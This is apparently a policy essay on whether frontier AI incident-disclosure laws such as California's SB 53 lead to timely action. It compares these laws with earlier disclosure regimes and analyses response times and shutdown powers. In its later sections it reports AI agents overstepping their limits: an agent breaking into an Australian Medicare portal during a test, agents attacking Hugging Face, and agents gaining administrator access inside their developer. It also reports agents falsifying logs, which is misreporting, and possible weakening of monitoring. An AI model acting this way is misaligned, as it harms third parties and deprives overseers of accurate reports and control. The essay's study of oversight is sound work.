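New York and Pennsylvania began requiring the publication of death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. A surgeon can improve this figure by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the formula leaves out. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and three co-authors compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication. They found that bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, while sicker patients had worse results. They concluded that publishing the rates did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

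*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites this study to show how partial disclosure can distort behaviour. A frontier developer could similarly protect its record by choosing easy tests or keeping outside evaluators away from the models most likely to embarrass it.

The Toxics Release Inventory seems a more encouraging case at first. A 1986 law requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the federal government publishes the figures for each factory. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public or the press had reacted. Their managers may have feared bad publicity or been surprised by the totals when they had to add them up.

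The reported figures may be inaccurate, because factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the companies' reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the change in the monitor readings. They also checked the first digit of each figure, since in many sets of measurements 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some factories were reporting inaccurately.

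After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, Congress soon required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website, so the rule made it possible to test whether it matters where a company discloses something. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared mines owned by registered companies with other mines. In the registered companies' mines, safety citations and injuries each fell by more than a tenth relative to the other mines, and labour productivity fell by about 1 per cent.

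This result suggests that a law can make a meaningful difference even if it only requires companies to publish what they already publish. Executives and investors may pay more attention to a safety record when it appears beside the profits. The explosion might also have put extra pressure on large, well-known mining companies, in which case the rule explains only part of the result. A similar rule for frontier AI would cost little, but it would not cover privately held developers.

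In 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Other states copied the law at different times. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these differences and Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 to estimate the laws' effect. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an estimated 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, which covered fewer years, found no statistically significant effect. The estimate also relies on victims' complaints, and many victims never complain or never learn how the thief obtained their details.

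A breach notice goes directly to someone who can act on it, for example by canceling a credit card. Under SB 53, developers must report incidents to the state, but they do not have to warn victims such as Hugging Face.

### How frontier AI compares

These cases suggest four conditions that help disclosure work. Readers need a measure for comparing companies and a choice they can make in response. The reported events should be frequent enough to show whether a company is improving, and someone outside the company should be able to check its figures. The next table compares frontier AI with the other industries.

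| Disclosure | Comparable measure | Users with a choice | Frequent events | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Letter grade | Diners can eat elsewhere | Yes | County inspectors |
| Heart surgery | Adjusted death rate | Some patients can choose | Yes | Partial |
| Toxic releases | Quantity of each chemical | Neighbours can rarely move | Yes | Air monitors, for some chemicals |
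| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Investors can sell their shares | Yes | Federal inspectors |
| Data breaches | None | Victims can protect their accounts | Yes | Little |
| Frontier AI under SB 53 | Few agreed measures | Customers have few suppliers; bystanders have no choice | Small incidents, but not catastrophes | None required |

Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when nobody agrees on what to measure, when the risk is hard to explain clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. Frontier AI has all three problems to some degree. Guha and colleagues see no clear path to technical consensus on how to measure qualities such as trustworthiness. SB 53 avoids the issue by letting each developer set its own thresholds.

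Developers could report some useful facts without sharing a theory of risk. California could ask every developer how many times a model had escaped a test environment and how many hours the company took to notice. A standard format for these facts might matter as much as the legal duty to report them. In Los Angeles, restaurants that could choose whether to display their grade cards improved almost as much as restaurants that had to display them, although those with a choice may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

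A single safety score for each model would be riskier. Leslie himself warned against copying the restaurant grades everywhere, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health maintenance organisations, which combine medical insurance with care, might chase the best grade even if it was based on the wrong criteria. Frontier developers have the money and skill to do the same, and they know their models far better than whoever would design the score.

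The lack of choice is a serious weakness, but disclosure may work despite it. A business that dislikes one developer's safety record has only a few alternatives, which may all have the same fault. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Households cannot usually choose their water supplier either, yet Weil and colleagues cite research showing that water agencies acted in advance when they had to disclose contaminants. Fear of embarrassment can apparently replace competition for customers. It works only if outsiders can recognise an embarrassing figure, so vague reports would remove this pressure too.

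Verification is the condition that California could most easily improve. The state's working group warned that transparency is necessary but insufficient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was dangerous while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack. Weak federal regulation also overrode stronger action by the states, as a weak national AI law could.

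The report also describes how oil companies accurately modelled global warming decades ago but publicly played it down. In both industries, a duty to disclose internal research might have saved many years of argument. But it might also have led the companies to commission less research, so the history supports combining disclosure with independent investigation more strongly than disclosure alone.

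Outside audits can also fail. Enron had an outside auditor, but investors still lost their savings when the energy company collapsed in 2001. Fung and colleagues describe the collapse as a failure of the country's oldest and most trusted disclosure system, the rules on corporate accounts. Illinois's audits of frontier developers will therefore be more useful if officials can compare them with evidence from another source, as de Marchi and Hamilton did with the air monitors. That evidence could come from government tests of the same model or from the records of companies that a model has attacked.

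Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems are more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The ones that grew stronger had well-organised users, benefited at least some of the companies that had to disclose, and produced information that people could understand. Disclosures under SB 53 have a few determined readers, such as the Midas Project, and at least one developer, Anthropic, wants its rivals to publish as much as it does. But the law mostly fails to produce information that people can understand.

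### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation's system for learning from small failures does not depend on customers or publicity. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

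Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff have been able to voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, remove the names, look for recurring hazards, and alert the aviation regulator and the industry. In return for a report made within ten days, the regulator will normally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

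California's incident reports are confidential, like NASA's, but the two systems otherwise have little in common. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year from people who were there, mostly about events that hurt nobody, and specialists read them to warn everyone else. Under SB 53, a company reports a few very serious events to an emergency agency, which may pass the report to the state's lawyers. An engineer at a frontier developer who accidentally gives a model too much access has no system like NASA's for reporting the mistake.

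An aviation-style reporting system would suit frontier AI in some respects. It can work even if customers have no choice and there is no agreed measure of risk, because analysts can learn from a written account of a single event. Its limited immunity for people who report is a working example of a partial safe harbour.

The small number of developers would make it harder to keep reports anonymous, and a report of a near miss might reveal an unreleased model's abilities to competitors. Pilots also have a stronger motive to report than AI engineers do, because they are on board when an aircraft crashes. A body that handled such reports would need staff who understand frontier models, and it would have to persuade engineers that their employers could not identify them.

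The number of crashes the aviation reporting system has prevented is hard to estimate. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots are more willing to report. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved during the same decades. The case for the system rests mainly on particular hazards that analysts spotted and on the obvious lesson of the Dulles crash.

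### Rare disasters

We can't learn from these studies whether disclosure would prevent an AI catastrophe. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and researchers still took almost 15 years to discover that an outbreak could explain the apparent success of the restaurant grades. Ideally, the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers will never lead to even one event for researchers to study.

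Suppose that AI would cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average, and that a disclosure law might halve this rate. If catastrophes happen independently of each other, the chance of a decade without one is:

e^(−1) = 37 per cent if the law does nothing

e^(−0.5) = 61 per cent if the law halves the rate

After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who began by thinking the law was equally likely to work or to do nothing should put the chance that it works at only 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.37), or 62 per cent. Researchers would need at least 200 years of records to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. It would be just as hard to prove that the law does nothing.

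Public warnings about rare disasters also have a discouraging precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government introduced a colour-coded scale for terrorism threats. Fung and colleagues report that each rise in the threat level left millions of people unsure what to do, and that comedians soon joked about the scale. Unlike reports under SB 53, these warnings came from the government rather than a company. But a report to Cal OES that an internal model poses a "materially increased" risk could cause the same confusion if nobody has decided in advance how to respond.

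The pace of AI development also makes it harder to learn from disclosure laws. Kitchens and coal mines change slowly, so a lesson from one year usually applies in the next. If AI progresses smoothly, studying the effects of SB 53 on one generation of models may teach researchers something about the next. But if progress is sudden, the models will have changed before anyone finishes the study.

When catastrophes are too rare to analyse, researchers can measure smaller events. Congress changed the rules for mining companies because of an explosion, but Christensen and his co-authors counted citations and injuries, which are common enough to analyse. California could count escapes from test environments, failures of monitoring and attacks on outsiders. A fall in these figures would be evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe if small failures and catastrophes have the same causes, such as careless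 testing. It would be much weaker evidence if the greatest danger comes from a new ability that has not yet caused any small failures.

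## Whether reports lead to timely action

Researchers could learn from counting small failures over several years, but officials who receive a report about one alarming model may have only weeks to respond. The report will not prevent harm if it arrives too late or if its readers have no power to act.

### The timing condition

A response to a dangerous event takes six steps:

1. The developer, or a victim, detects the event.
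2. Someone reports it to a public body.
3. People with the right expertise work out what the report means.
4. Officials decide what to do.
5. They obtain the legal authority to do it, unless they already have it.
6. A company or an agency carries out the decision.

Officials can prevent serious harm only if these steps take less time in total than the danger takes to develop:

t(detect) + t(report) + t(read) + t(decide) + t(authority) + t(implement) < t(harm)

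The last term is the time from the first warning event to the serious harm. It starts at the event itself because the danger can grow before anyone notices it. The sum is a cautious estimate because some steps can overlap, for example if legislators draft a bill while investigators are still working.

Recent estimates suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. The Institute for Progress uses a doubling time of roughly seven months. The next table shows how much such a measure would grow during four delays.

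| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (California's proposed incident deadline) | 1% | Under 1% |
| 15 days (SB 53's present deadline) | 9% | 5% |
| 3 months (usual interval between internal-use summaries) | 68% | 35% |
| 12 months (roughly SB 53's path from introduction to force) | Eightfold | 3.3-fold |

On either estimate, the reporting deadline matters far less than the time it takes to pass a law. SB 53 was not slow by legislative standards. Senator Scott Wiener added its main transparency duties in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and they took effect less than six months later. A capability that doubles every four months would still have grown 2.7-fold in that time.

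Suppose a model shows the first clear warning sign today, and serious harm becomes possible once models are four times as capable. If capability doubles every four months, officials have about 240 days to respond. If detection takes 50 days, reporting 15, expert reading 5, the decision 30 and implementation 10, the total is 110 days, which leaves about 130 to spare. If they also need a new law that takes a year, the total is 475 days, and the response comes almost eight months too late. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to two would save only 13 days.

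This calculation assumes smooth progress, because it uses the trend to predict how much time officials have. If progress is sudden, they may get no warning before the jump. A developer might expect its next model to reach a quarter of the dangerous level, then find that a single training run has taken the model past that level. The time left would then depend on how soon someone misused the model or the model escaped, which the growth rate would not help predict.

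The harm could happen within days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A report filed 15 days after the attack began would have arrived more than 12 days after it ended. Only defences already in place, such as secure test environments and live monitoring, are useful against an event that fast, though a report could still help prevent the next attack.

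In September 2026, the legislators behind the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI's progress "is likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

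### The Medicare portal breach

The early steps can take much longer than the reporting deadlines suggest. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during a test of an unreleased model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

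| Step | What happened (Australian dates) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent enters the portal on 19 June; OpenAI has recorded the breach by 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Report | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal on 10 September | At least 29 |
| Reading, decision and implementation | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline on 15 September | 5 |
| Total | | 88 |

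OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 88 days. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, the email would have arrived by 27 August, cutting the total to 74 days. A 48-hour deadline would have cut it to 61 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew what its agent had done.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That supports requiring a short notice first and a full report later. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

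The recipients lost some time too. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check. In an earlier and worse case, in September 2025, the Australian telephone company Optus sent two alerts about a network failure to the wrong government address, where they sat unnoticed for more than a day, according to Anadolu Agency's *Australian telecom sent alert to wrong emails during deadly outage* (2025). About 600 emergency calls failed, and three people died. Reading the alerts sooner might not have saved them, but governments can avoid this delay at little cost by giving companies one staffed address and testing it regularly.

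Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low-impact because it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. That rating was reasonable for the website, but it took little account of the danger of a model that breaks into government systems while doing research. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was better placed to judge the model, heard about the breach nine days after the email. When a minister's adviser asked, the agency's head of information security said it had not involved the institute. The public found out on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

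Services Australia could act the same day staff confirmed the flaw because it controlled the portal and needed nobody's permission to switch it off. Warning a victim can therefore be useful even when the government has no power over the developer, but SB 53 does not require such warnings. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving governments the power to pass warnings on to vulnerable companies, since a flaw in one company's software may expose many others.

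Detecting incidents costs much more than reporting them. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents it might have missed. Half a day of this review costs as much as the 1,000 hours of paperwork estimated earlier for a federal reporting rule. Monitoring agents while they work may be cheaper than searching old records, but under a law that mainly adds reporting duties, developers still decide how thoroughly to look for incidents.

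### Powers to act

Once officials understand a danger, their options depend heavily on their jurisdiction. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek a fine after a developer has broken the law, but it does not let the state stop a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that California currently has no authority to order an immediate shutdown.

The Attorney General has to persuade a judge to do more than fine a developer. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. A capability that doubles every four months would have almost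 doubled in that time.

When a danger is imminent, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the state needs evidence to get one. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Article 91 lets it demand documents from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request safeguards, restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw the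 model from the European market. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission therefore doesn't have to wait for a new law, although its own procedures take time. Its power to restrict a model applies to the European market, so it is poorly suited to the danger that appeared in July. Withdrawing a public model from Europe would not stop a company from testing an unreleased one in San Francisco.

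The US federal government has the most obvious interest in such a test but very little specific authority over it. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) notes that no federal law requires developers to report dangerous incidents. The leaders of the largest AI companies promised "robust internal controls" in a White House accord on 29 September, but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord's standards as voluntary. The 30-day testing period under Trump's June executive order is also voluntary.

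Federal officials can still use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible risks to consumers, according to Reuters, as cited in Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*. Reuters described it as the first formal US enforcement investigation focused on the dangers of AI agents acting on their own. Like Bonta, the FTC must build a case before it can force a company to change.

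Two bills before Congress would give federal agencies more information. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and periodically submit confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can greatly accelerate AI research. The Institute for Progress supports these reporting provisions. The reports would go to the federal government, which usually handles national security threats, but officials would still need the authority to act on them.

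### Whether agencies can understand the reports

Cal OES has experience with emergencies but little access to evidence about AI incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's reporting system would ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The law requires the agency to review reports but does not let it inspect a developer's logs or question its engineers. When Cal OES said in August that the July incident was not reportable, METR had not yet published its evidence that the agents had falsified their logs, and more staff alone would not have uncovered that evidence.

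The agency has begun to build expertise. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors on the Carnegie report, has since joined it. One specialist can recognise a vague or implausible report, but checking a company's claims takes a team with access to the company's systems.

California's November recommendations would bring in that expertise through licensed verification organisations, which would test models throughout their development and give the state their unredacted findings. Newsom's September order had suggested that each frontier company should have such an organisation working on its premises. Outside evaluators who were already on site could start reading the evidence on the day of an incident.

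Auditors might be reluctant to criticise a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reported. Under the recommendations, the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence. Both ideas are worth adopting, because reading a report quickly is of little use if the auditor has a reason to play down what it finds.

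CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models, has more relevant technical experience, but developers decide whether to give it access. The Institute for Progress says CAISI needs at least 184 staff and $84 million a year to manage rapid progress. The America First Policy Institute has recommended a similar budget of $50 million to $100 million. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI's independence matters even more than its size. It wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies and report directly to a senior official. Direct reporting would help avoid delays like the one in Australia, where the news spent days moving between offices.

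The EU's AI Office has the best legal access of the three, since the Commission can demand a model for evaluation. It can also hire independent experts, which makes a shortage of in-house specialists less serious. But by the end of November 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, so there is very little evidence of how quickly it can use them.

### What the 2026 incidents led to

Governments and companies did respond to the incidents of 2026. The next table shows where the information behind each response came from.

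| Response | Source of the information |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face stops the July attack | The victim's own detection |
| Bonta investigates and sues OpenAI | Public statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI, then answers to state investigators |
| A coalition of 15 states, led by Iowa, questions OpenAI | Public statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | OpenAI's own knowledge of the July incident |
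| Newsom orders a review of California's AI laws | Voluntary disclosures and press reports |
| Australia closes the portal and sets up a task force | OpenAI's voluntary email |
| The FTC investigates AI companies | Unclear |

None of these responses is known to have started with a report that SB 53 required. This is only weak evidence that such reports are useless, because the law was less than a year old and few events met its definition of a critical safety incident. Confidential reports could also have led to action that is not public. OpenAI's notice to the EU's AI Office comes closest to a mandatory report, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to send it, and outsiders do not know what the office did with it.

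The California investigation is better evidence for compelling companies to disclose incidents. OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators many more losses of control than it had published, so the state's power to investigate seems to have revealed more than SB 53's reporting rules or the company's own announcements. The state also complains that it still lacks details of those incidents, so even a subpoena did not produce a full account quickly.

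On 21 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

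The proposed monitoring duty is useful because it would address the longest delay in the Medicare case, but the definition is too narrow. It would leave out attacks on the developer itself, as well as an attack that disabled a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information. California alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. An agent with that access might be able to weaken the monitoring that OpenAI wants to require.

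California's official response has been quick for a government but slow compared with AI development. Newsom signed his order 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the state published its recommendations 61 days after that. The two steps took about four months, long enough for a capability on the faster trend to double. In September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to act immediately. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Australia is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027 and considering mandatory incident reports, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

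Companies can change course much faster. Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately and will add monitoring when it trains new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI had substantially increased the share of its computing power used to improve alignment (how well models follow their developers' intentions), to a "low double-digit percentage". A company can pause a risky test or training run within hours because it needs no new legal authority, but it can restart just as quickly. CalMatters reported that in September several industry leaders endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown, but their endorsement gives no public body the power to enforce one.

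### Deciding in advance

Governments can save the most time by agreeing, before a warning arrives, on what would justify action and who may take it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and choose the safeguards each would trigger. The paper compares such measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which limit losses.

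One Chinese proposal, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, sets two thresholds. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra safeguards and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", its developer may have to restrict its release or further development. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must define at least one level of risk above that of their current models and estimate when their models will pass the highest level they have defined, so that authorities can prepare.

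The right place for a warning threshold depends on how long the response takes. If D is the dangerous level, T is the response time and d is the doubling time, the warning must come no later than:

W = D × 2^(−T/d)

If capability doubles every four months, an agency that needs 475 days, as in the earlier example, has to act when a model reaches about 7 per cent of the dangerous level. Few people would take such an early warning seriously. An agency that already has the legal authority, and needs 110 days, can wait until the model reaches 53 per cent. It would then have much better evidence and raise fewer false alarms.

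Jumps in capability between models require a larger margin. If one model can be three times as capable as the last, the agency should divide its threshold by three, which lowers it from 53 to about 18 per cent. A tenfold jump could still take a model from below that threshold to well above the dangerous level. No practical threshold can cover every possible jump, so developers would still need to contain and test each new model as if it might be far more capable than they expect.

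California's recommendations would give officials a standing power to order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refused to contain the model itself. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate. The recommendations also call for developers to show that they can shut their models down, since an order would achieve little otherwise.

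An emergency power to halt AI models could do serious damage if misused. A governor might use it to punish an unfriendly company or help a rival, and halting a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it. The non-binding guidelines that the Institute for Progress recommends would reduce this danger, but officials might then spend the first weeks of an emergency arguing about whether the guidelines apply.

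A threshold may also single out the wrong models. Officials could halt a harmless model because it did well on a hacking test, and miss one with a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for. They could not recall a model whose weights were already public. Wiener told Mission Local that anyone can already download "countless" open-source models, many of them developed abroad.

The proposed requirement of "compelling" evidence for a halt would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also rule out some sensible ones. Suppose a one-week halt would cost $200 million and could prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The halt would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 2 per cent, but evidence of a 3 per cent chance is hardly "compelling". California could allow a halt of a few days on weaker evidence and require a judge to approve anything longer. This would give the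 state time to examine the model and limit the damage an official could do by abusing the power before a court intervened.

California is also considering ways to give officials more time before a danger develops. The Governor of California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which might let the state see a sharp acceleration coming. If a cap kept the doubling time at four months instead of letting it fall to one, officials would have 240 days instead of 60 before capabilities quadrupled, and the 110-day response would arrive in time. But if the danger proved small, a cap would be much worse for society than a reporting requirement, because it could delay new medicines and other benefits of faster research.
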